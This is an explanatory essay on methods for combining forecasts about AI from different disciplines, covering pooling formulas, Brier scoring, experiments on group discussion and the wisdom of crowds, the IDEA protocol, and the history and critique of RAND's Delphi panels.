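# Combining the judgments of different disciplines about the future of AI

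## Why forecasts about AI need several disciplines, and the ways to combine them

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) means judging what AI systems will be able to do, how people will use them and what the effects will be. Computer scientists, economists, security scholars and professional forecasters work on parts of this problem, and they often reach different answers. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried various ways to combine such answers, including anonymous questionnaires, computer models and international panels.

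### One question in three parts

One example is the question of whether AI will greatly raise economic growth in the United States by 2050. The economy grew by about 2.4% a year between 2021 and 2025. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups what the rate would be in the late 2040s. The median economist expected 2.5%, and the median AI expert (from a group of AI company staff and policy researchers) expected 3.0%. Other publications contain arguments for growth of around 30%. Choosing one of these numbers requires answering at least three questions.

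One question is what AI systems will be able to do. Computer scientists study this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing each new system, and a newer line of research collects experts' predictions about capabilities. But a benchmark result only shows how a system performs on a test, and the people who build the test have no special knowledge of how soon a hospital chain, for example, will reorganise its work around a system that passes it.

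How firms and states will adopt AI and compete over it is a separate question. Economists and historians of technology study how inventions spread. The economists in the survey often compared AI with electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to measurably raise productivity. States complicate the comparison because they subsidise chip factories, restrict exports and buy weapons, and a government that fears a rival may deploy AI sooner than a firm would. Political scientists and security scholars study these decisions.

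AI's effects on people include changes in growth, jobs, wages, the distribution of wealth, health, political power and the chance of a catastrophe. Macroeconomists and labour economists study the economic effects, while risk analysts, lawyers and philosophers work on the rest. Even for jobs, standard economic models do not settle the short-run effect, because automating some of a worker's tasks can raise the value of the others.

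No single field can forecast the future of AI on its own, because each relies on assumptions from other fields. Karger and colleagues contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who review models in which growth keeps accelerating once AI can automate both production and research. These economists agree on much of the theory but make very different assumptions about what AI systems will be able to do, so part of their dispute is about computer science.

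The survey's own figures show how the parts fit together. Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, where "rapid" means that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists on average gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 under the three were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting each growth rate by its probability gives about 2.5%, which is also what the median economist forecast directly. Now suppose a computer scientist persuades them that rapid progress has a 50% chance, with 40% for moderate and 10% for slow. The weighted figure rises only to 2.9%. If they instead keep their old probabilities but come to expect 10% growth under rapid progress, it rises to 3.4%. (This is rough arithmetic, as it mixes means with medians.)

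Splitting a question into parts also helps show where people disagree. In a 2022 tournament on risks to human survival, AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters both put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at around 90%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. But the experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by that date at 3%, while the forecasters put it at 0.38%. The two groups disagreed mainly about what would follow from the technology.

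However, the later of these three parts also affect the earlier ones. Revenue from adoption pays for the next generation of AI systems, and an accident may bring regulation that slows both research and use. So multiplying one number from each field is not enough.

### Five ways to combine judgments

The easiest method is to collect probabilities from several people and combine them into a single number with a pooling formula, without any discussion. A decision-maker can use that number at once, but can't learn from it why people gave the probabilities they did.

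Structured exchange preserves the reasons behind experts' forecasts. In a Delphi study, experts answer repeated anonymous questionnaires, see the group's answers and arguments between rounds, and may revise their own. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree jointly design questions or tests that could settle their dispute. Such projects can produce revised estimates and a list of cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger question. Whether the estimates also improve depends a good deal on how the organisers structure the discussion.

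Researchers can also put the same questions to experts in several fields and compare their answers in a table. The experts don't have to meet, but the questions have to be worded exactly. Engineers and economists may interpret "AI will transform the economy" differently, so it is better to ask about something they will understand the same way, such as average annual economic growth in 2045–2049. Comparing conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event happens, can show whether two groups disagree about the AI or about the economy.

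A joint model goes further by linking the fields' theories. In an integrated assessment model, each field supplies a module, and each module's output is another's input. For example, computing power determines capabilities, capabilities determine automation, automation determines economic output, and economic output funds more computing power. This is the method suited to questions that involve feedback. Researchers get a causal map and can use the model to answer "what if" questions, and specialists can inspect the module from their own field. But a bad assumption in one module affects every result that depends on it.

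Finally, a panel drawn from several fields can write a joint statement. The standing of its signatories may matter more to a government than a probability does. But because every member has to accept the wording, it can be vague. A sentence such as "experts disagree about the likelihood" can cover anything from one in a thousand to one in five.

Actual projects mix these methods. A Delphi study that reports the median answer, for instance, has used a pooling formula as well.

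### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

In an adversarial collaboration between people concerned about AI risk and people skeptical of it, the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 20%, and the skeptical group put the probability of the same catastrophe at 0.12%. An outsider who sees both estimates has to decide what to believe.

The arithmetic mean is (20% + 0.12%) / 2, or about 10%.

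The geometric mean uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832. The square root of 4 times 832 is about 58, and odds of 1 to 58 correspond to a probability of about 1.7%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the two methods linear and logarithmic pooling, the second because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

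One result is almost six times the other. A government that had decided to act on any risk above 5% would act under only one of the two formulas.

The two means also respond differently when a group changes its estimate. If the skeptical group divides its estimate by ten, to 0.012%, the arithmetic mean stays at 10% while the geometric mean falls from 1.7% to about 0.5%. If the concerned group doubles its estimate to 40%, the arithmetic mean also doubles, but the geometric mean rises only to about 2.8%. For rare events, then, the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the most worried group's estimate, while the geometric mean also reflects how sure a skeptical group is that nothing will happen.

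The correct formula depends on how the two numbers came about. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which each of a range of formulas is correct. Averaging probabilities is right when one of several alternative accounts applies and nobody knows which. An outsider is in this position if they think that one group understands AI and the other does not, but cannot tell which is which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging from a similar starting point, with two experts who say 10% and 1%. Pooling in log-odds is exact in other situations, for example when both reports exaggerate or understate the strength of the evidence by the same known factor and the weights correct for it.

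A third formula shows how much can hang on such conditions. If the two groups started from the same prior probability π and then saw independent evidence, their odds o₁ and o₂ combine as

o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π.

This method gives about 0.03% with a prior of 50%, which is lower than either group's estimate, and 2.9% with a prior of 1%. The method suits this case poorly whatever the prior, because people who have read the same papers and each other's arguments do not have independent evidence.

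Experience can partly settle which formula to use. Tammet and colleagues cite studies of forecasting tournaments in which researchers improved the scores by averaging log-odds and then moving the result further from even odds. But the questions in those tournaments had known answers, and there is no comparable record for catastrophes that have never happened. Choosing a formula also doesn't settle which group is right.

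### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

To find out who is right, forecasters need outcomes and a way to score their forecasts. The usual measure, the Brier score, comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. For each forecast, the differences between the stated probability of each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not) are squared and added up. The Brier score is the average of these sums over all forecasts, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it stays dry. Perfect forecasts score 0 and the worst score 2. Many later studies count only the squared difference for the event itself, which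 halves every score in a yes-or-no case.

Brier gave an example of ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and somebody with no skill who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.42. That 30% is a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Good forecasters tend to start from a base rate and then adjust. They can draw on long statistical series for American economic growth, but nothing comparable exists for an AI-caused catastrophe, and much of the argument about it is over which past cases, if any, should count.

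Researchers also use repeated scoring to identify superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues use the label for people who came in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, or who did very well on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. Their advantage lasted several years, so it was not just luck. But it was on geopolitical questions, and a good record on those does not automatically carry over to forecasts about 2050 or 2100.

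AI programs now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). In a summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best programs, but the margin was too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the problems still to solve, and splitting a question into parts depends on conditional forecasts.

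Scoring helps much less in choosing between the forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. If the period passes without a catastrophe, neither group should be astonished, because the skeptics gave that outcome a 99.88% chance and the concerned group gave it 80%. An observer who initially trusted both groups equally should then favour the skeptics by about 56 to 44.

### Agreement, accuracy and the differences inside a field

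A method can bring people's forecasts closer together without making them more accurate. For example, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, among other things, whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. As an interviewer remarks in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the base rate was thin because people had solved only one of the seven problems.

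It happened in 2026, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Events with a 10% chance do happen, so one case is weak evidence against the forecasters. But on Brier's original scale, a 10% forecast for 2027 gets a penalty of 1.62, compared with 0.50 for a 50% forecast, and the agreement between the groups did not reduce that penalty.

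Other forecasts have missed too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results concern capabilities, where one would expect computer scientists to have an edge, and do not test forecasts of growth in 2050.

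Opinions on the mathematics question also varied widely, even though the medians were similar. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts about the economy, where differences between groups were small compared with differences within them. On average, economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the general public 18.1%. A quarter of the economists said 6.7% or less, and another quarter said 20% or more.

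Combining disciplines should help when their experts disagree because each group knows something the others do not. But if experts within one field disagree with each other just as much, their training cannot be the main reason for the disagreement, and the views of a panel of one economist and one computer scientist will mostly depend on which two people the organisers happened to invite.

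## Experiments on when discussion improves a group's estimates

The average of a group's estimates is often closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. Psychologists and sociologists have run many experiments on whether discussion strengthens or weakens this effect. Their results conflict, partly because discussion can make a group's members more accurate but their average less accurate.

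### Which errors averaging removes

For any set of numerical estimates, the squared error of the group's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates:

(x̄ − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here T is the true value, xᵢ is one person's estimate and x̄ is the mean of all the estimates.

Suppose the true value is 25 and three people estimate 10, 20 and 60. Their mean is 30, so the group's squared error is 5² = 25. The individual squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, which average about 492. The variance of the estimates is about 467, and 492 − 467 = 25, the group's squared error.

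The three people then talk and revise their estimates to 35, 40 and 45. The average individual squared error falls by half, to about 242. But the mean is now 40, so the group's squared error rises from 25 to 225. The variance falls from 467 to about 17, which leaves much less disagreement for averaging to cancel out.

Since variance is never negative, the mean can't do worse than the members on average, though it can do worse than the best of them. Disagreement doesn't by itself make the mean more accurate. If a fourth person joins the original three and says 500, the variance rises sharply, but the mean moves to 147.5.

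Mixing fields helps only if the fields make different errors. If two economists' estimates are both 10 points too high, their average is also 10 points too high. Replacing one of them with a computer scientist whose estimate is 10 points too low makes the average correct, but if the computer scientist's estimate is also 10 points too high, the average doesn't change.

With more people, the result depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size that are zero on average, the expected squared error of their mean is

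σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n,

where σ² is one forecaster's expected squared error and ρ is the average correlation between two forecasters' errors. Suppose two economists' errors correlate at 0.6. Averaging ten economists then leaves 64% of a single forecaster's expected squared error. Five economists and five computer scientists leave 44% if the correlation is 0.6 within each field and 0.2 between the fields. If it is 0.6 between the fields as well, the mixed group is no better than the ten economists. That could easily happen with AI, where people from different departments often read the same few forecasts.

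### When people see only each other's numbers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people learn each other's estimates but can't talk. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, with each student in a separate cubicle. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006 (198). They answered each question five times, and between rounds they saw either no estimates from the group, the mean of the group's estimates, or everybody's estimates, depending on the question. They earned money for accurate answers but not for agreeing with each other.

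Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the variance of the students' estimates without significantly reducing the group's error. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, yet the students became more confident. A government that consulted such a group might well take its close agreement as evidence that the estimates were accurate.

However, the study's title slightly overstates its results. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the identity implies that the average individual error fell. Becker (2018), in a dissertation on the wisdom of crowds, notes that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data found this decrease. Becker also argues that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's error.

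The choice between arithmetic and geometric means matters here too. When students estimated Switzerland's population density, which is 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, the arithmetic mean of their first estimates was 2,644 because a few guesses were enormous. The geometric mean was 132. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured the group's error using the logarithms of the estimates.

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) varied whose answers people could see. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Everyone first answered alone and then revised twice. Most people were in networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to before each revision. In 13 decentralized networks, everyone had the same number of connections, while in 13 centralized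 ones, one person had far more than the rest. The other 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

The groups' estimates reliably became more accurate in the decentralized networks. In the centralized networks, the central person's estimate dominated, and the group's estimate was as likely to get worse as to get better.

The researchers explain this with a simple model, in which

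new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average estimate of one's connections.

The weight α measures how firmly someone sticks to their own estimate. In the earlier example, the estimates were 10, 20 and 60, and the true value was 25. If everyone sees everyone else's estimate and α is 0.5, the estimates become 25, 27.5 and 37.5, and their mean is still 30. If the person who said 20 has an α of 0.8, the mean falls to 28.5, which is closer to the truth. If the person who said 60 has the α of 0.8 instead, the mean rises to 34.5.

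The shape of the network can have the same effect. Suppose α is 0.5 for everyone, and two of the people see only the third person's estimate, while the third sees both of theirs. The mean becomes 27.5 if the third person said 20, and 37.5 if the third person said 60.

So discussion in a decentralized group should help if accurate people revise less, and there is some evidence that they do. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed the Zurich data and, according to Becker, found that students whose estimates were closer to the truth changed them less. But the first estimates matter too. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of centralization depends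 on how those estimates are distributed. That fits the example above, where a central person helps or harms the group depending on what that person believed at the start.

### When small groups talk

Conversation lets people exchange reasons as well as numbers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on this at a public event in Buenos Aires with an audience of 5,180. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each of eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everybody answered all eight again alone.

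The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete records, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' answers had a 49% smaller error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. A second chance to think cannot explain this, because the average improved by less than 3% on the questions nobody had discussed. The groups' answers also did not match any of seven simple formulas for combining first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants most often said they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

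Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but moved different groups' estimates further apart, so averaging across groups could still cancel out errors. The average of the revised estimates of five people from five different groups was more accurate than the average of all the first estimates in the auditorium. An organiser with 20 experts might therefore get better estimates by splitting them into four separate groups than by having them all discuss together, although Navajas and colleagues did not test a single group of 20.

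They link this drift to group polarization, the tendency of a group's joint decision to be more extreme than its members' average opinion. In Buenos Aires it did little harm, because the groups drifted in different directions. It would do more harm if all the groups leaned the same way from the start. For instance, if an organiser recruits only people who expect rapid AI progress, separate discussions could all end with even bolder forecasts, and averaging them would not remove the error.

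Such groups do not always polarize, though. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 study of people and AI models as judges of debates, cites a 2019 experiment in which social influence made people more accurate and less polarized even where they had political biases.

In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) studied what successful groups talk about by recording the online chats of 125 groups of four. Some groups combined their members' first guesses, while others broke the problem into parts, for example by estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower as 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each. Groups that relied more on breaking the problem down made smaller errors, although the correlation was weak (−0.20).

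To test whether breaking problems down caused the improvement, the researchers randomly assigned another 60 groups either to use this method or to combine their first estimates. The groups that broke problems down did better, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.04). In a third study, people who used the method in a group improved more than people who used it alone. These participants were not specialists. The benefit might be larger when each part of a question belongs to a different expert's field, but the experiments did not test that.

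### Teams in a forecasting tournament

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a much longer experiment on events that had not yet happened, unlike the Buenos Aires questions, which already had answers. The experiment was part of the IARPA tournament that also produced the first superforecasters. Over two seasons between 2011 and 2013, participants forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

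In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25. They also gave some participants about 45 minutes of training. One version taught them to use base rates, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

The table gives average Brier scores from the first year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Scores are on Brier's original scale (lower is better).

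| How people worked | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams, with probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Teams and training each improved accuracy in both years. In the first year, untrained teams had only a small lead at the beginning of a question and a much larger one at the end, which makes sense if team members helped each other partly by sharing news as it came in. In the second year, untrained teams were clearly ahead from the first week (0.38 against 0.46), so sharing news can't be the whole explanation.

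The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because teams were also taught how to explain forecasts and criticise each other constructively. The scores also measure individual accuracy, and the identity at the start of this section shows that individuals can improve while the average of their forecasts gets worse. Mellers and colleagues won the tournament in both years, but they used teams, training and a pooling formula that gave better forecasters more weight and moved the result away from even odds.

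In the second year, the 60 best forecasters worked in five elite teams, which scored 0.07 in the last week of a question, while regular teams scored 0.16 (lower is better). None of the 60 worked alone, so nobody knows how much of their lead came from working together.

Teams can also be wrong together. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, close to the base rate, and lowered their forecasts as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the organisers counted this as such a confrontation. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

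### Information that only one member holds

Another weakness of teams is that they tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. Stasser and Titus described this in 1985, and Mellers and colleagues also mention it.

Suppose three experts are judging how fast hospitals will adopt an AI system. All three know two reasons to expect rapid adoption. Only the engineer knows about an unsolved reliability problem, only the lawyer knows about a liability rule, and only the economist knows about a budget limit. Each expert therefore knows two reasons for rapid adoption and one against it, but the group knows two for and three against. If they spend the meeting on the reasons they share, they will wrongly agree that adoption will be rapid and feel that three fields have confirmed it.

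This would defeat the purpose of a panel drawn from several disciplines. An organiser can reduce the risk by asking each member in advance for considerations the others are unlikely to know.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from measuring different things. The students in Zurich and the forecasters in the tournament both became more accurate individually. Lorenz and colleagues emphasised that the group's average didn't improve, while Mellers and colleagues emphasised the individual scores.

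Another difference is that participants in Buenos Aires could give reasons, while those in Zurich saw only numbers, so a student who knew something useful could not explain it. This can't fully account for the different results, because the decentralized groups in Becker's experiment also saw only numbers, and their estimates improved.

Who talks to whom matters because an influential member's error spreads to everyone else. Accurate members have more influence if they revise their estimates less than others do. In the Zurich data they did revise less, but those questions were about facts, and a person who half-remembers a fact has a good reason to hold firm. Experts on AI may hold firm because of their reputation or general outlook, in which case firmness is a poor sign of accuracy.

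It also matters whether people make their first estimates alone. All the participants in Zurich and Buenos Aires did, and so did everyone in Becker's networks, but committees often start with somebody giving an opinion. Becker describes a model by the economist Abhijit Banerjee in which people decide one after another and each sees the earlier decisions. If the first person has misleading information, everyone after them can rationally follow, even though most would have decided correctly alone. Their private information then never reaches the group. So these experiments may overstate how much discussion helps in meetings where people have not written down an estimate beforehand.

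### The IDEA protocol

Several researchers have built these precautions into a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, describes it as follows:

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question independently and gives a private, anonymous first estimate.
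3. The organisers combine the estimates and give the experts feedback.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

The private first estimate prevents an early speaker from influencing everyone's starting point. Discussion then lets the experts share reasons and clear up misunderstandings about the question. Since the second estimate is also private, an expert who remains unconvinced can say so without defying the group, and the final answer doesn't require consensus. IDEA is a modified form of the Delphi method, which has a mixed record in tests. A facilitator still has to draw out information that only one expert has, because the five steps don't guarantee that it will come up.

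*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that the protocol performed well in forecasting geopolitical events, compared with an equally weighted average of probabilities and with a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. For *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which worked remotely to make judgements about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They present the case as evidence that the protocol can improve judgements even when time and money are short. This matters because conservation projects can rarely pay for face-to-face meetings or a trained facilitator (Methods Blog, *Who to Trust?*, 2018). These studies are better evidence for the protocol as a whole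 than for any particular step.

### Questions without an answer to check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers the researchers already had or could soon check. Tournament questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and regular scores helped forecasters learn. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where it is easy to judge whether a group is right and nobody has a reason to answer strategically. Neither condition holds for a panel on AI policy whose members work for AI companies or campaign against them.

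Lorenz and colleagues suspected that people follow each other even more on questions without a known answer. They added that long-term predictions can change the outcome, as when a pessimistic climate forecast leads to new policies. A forecast of an AI catastrophe might likewise lead a government to prevent it, and observers would then struggle to tell whether the forecast had been a useful warning or a mistake.

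Organisers can still collect first estimates privately, keep groups separate and record the reasons for every change. These precautions make it easier to see why people changed their estimates, but on a question about 2100 nobody will know for decades whether the changes made the estimates more accurate. The organisers of the 2022 tournament on risks to human survival used teams despite this uncertainty.

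## The first Delphi panels on future technology, 1963 to 1964

The Delphi method comes from RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and their colleagues there needed expert judgments on questions that no theory or data could settle. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) lists several problems with gathering such judgments in a meeting. A persuasive speaker can win people over with a poor argument, people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public, and they tend to go along with the majority. The RAND researchers wanted experts to exchange information and reasons, as committee members do, without these pressures.

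*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early experiment meant to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. Four economists, an electronics engineer, a systems analyst and a specialist in physical vulnerability estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need for a crippling attack on the United States. Their first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. After several questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360. The highest estimate had fallen from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the true number lay between them. The work stayed secret for about ten years.

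### How the questionnaires work

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the Delphi method: anonymity, feedback between rounds, and a statistic that expresses the group's opinion. Organisers usually report the median and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) explains that in the standard version, organisers invite people whose answers fall outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them.

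In the first round of the 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer asked a panel on science to name inventions that the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years. They compiled the answers into a list of 49 items, including chemical control over heredity. In the second round, each panellist divided 100% probability among several future periods for each item. The organisers used this to work out the year by which each panellist thought the item had an even chance of being achieved. For control over heredity, the median year was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033.

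The organisers then limited the question to correcting hereditary defects and asked anyone who gave an especially early or late date to explain why. The median moved to 2000 and the range shrank to 1989–2015. In the last round, the organisers relayed a minority's argument that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which was beyond their reach. The median stayed at 2000 and the range narrowed to 1990–2010.

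This was a good forecast. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported that they had used gene therapy to treat infants born with a severe immune deficiency, without needing to treat an embryo.

### Six panels and 82 experts

The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each received four questionnaires, about two months apart. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least once. The respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists, 9 social scientists and 5 writers. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were among the outsiders.

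Each panel's answers depended partly on matters that another panel was judging. The population panel expected growth to slow, and most of its members thought that poor food production and distribution would limit the fall in the death rate. The science panel expected plenty of synthetic food, and the automation panel doubted that the world would soon share its wealth fairly. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether the population panel would have stayed so optimistic about avoiding famine after another round or two of examining reasons. They had sent everyone copies of all the questionnaires, but nobody was assigned to make the six sets of forecasts consistent.

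### What the panels got right and wrong

The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station by 2000 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
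| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not by 2000 |
| Correction of some hereditary defects | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 2000 |
| Brain–computer link that extends intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Implants let some paralysed people control computers |
| International agreements that use automation's output to guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | 2018–2100 | None so far |

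The automation panel predicted several other developments for 1974 to 1979. Computer searches of legal information and direct links from shops to banks to check credit arrived roughly on time. But machines that translate with correct grammar came about four decades late. The panel also expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce in those years, which didn't happen.

Almost all members of the automation panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The rest thought that countermeasures would prevent the worst effects. Members rated ten measures that they had proposed, giving the highest overall ratings to creating new kinds of jobs and retraining people, and the lowest to laws protecting household and service jobs from automation.

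The panel's forecasts seem to have been more accurate about finding and sending information than about language and reasoning. Its forecast about machine intelligence was about three decades too early, whereas Todd found recent forecasts that underestimated progress.

Outside computing, the combined forecasts included a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion fewer than the actual number.

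### How a range can narrow without anyone learning

On questions that four of the panels answered more than once, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. This could mean that people had learned from each other's reasons, but the range would shrink by the same amount if everyone ignored the reasons and moved three-eighths of the way towards the median, which would stay the same. The students in Zurich converged without hearing any reasons.

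The wording of the questions also changed. Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and a quarter or more of the answers were "never". They then asked instead about a machine that comprehends IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the range was 1985–2025. Finally, they explained that "comprehends" only meant being able to respond to printed questions in English, and the range narrowed to 1984–2000. Much of this agreement may have come from making the task clearer and easier. The narrower range was also less accurate, because the earlier one had extended into the 2020s.

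The respondents also changed from one questionnaire to the next. Ten people returned the automation panel's first questionnaire and 19 returned the last. Only 15% of those who took part answered all four. On the science panel, the organisers dropped 22 items on which opinions differed, so nobody knows whether the panel would have converged on them.

Sometimes people share a source of error from the beginning. The space panel agreed closely about events in the following 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable its members expected to follow. Governments later changed their plans, which no feedback within the panel would have revealed.

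The panelists agreed less about more distant events. When their median answer was x years away, the middle half of their answers ran on average from about 2x/3 to 5x/3 years away. For an event with a median date of 2000, as forecast in 1964, that range would be about 1988 to 2024, and a quarter of the answers would be later than that.

### Tests of Delphi's accuracy

Dalkey reported that in RAND's experiments the range of answers narrowed mostly between the first two rounds, and that accuracy improved from round to round on questions whose answers the researchers could check.

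Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate people's estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, worse in one, and tied in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

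This is fairly good evidence that a Delphi study beats an unstructured meeting. It is weaker evidence about the 1964 forecasts, because many of the experiments used students and simplified feedback.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

By the early 1970s, companies and governments had sponsored hundreds of Delphi studies. Sackman, who worked at RAND itself, was one of the method's harshest critics. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he examined about 150 publications on the method and judged it by the standards psychologists apply to questionnaires and experiments.

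Sackman objected that organisers had no consistent way of choosing experts, and that experts' answers often looked no different from those of laypeople. He also argued that vague questions produced ambiguous results and that participants gave snap judgments on complex matters. His main objection was that feedback could produce agreement through group suggestion, which organisers then presented as real consensus. Without an independent check on the answers, nobody could tell whether agreement came from group suggestion or real consensus. Sackman recommended that institutions, companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until researchers had validated it experimentally.

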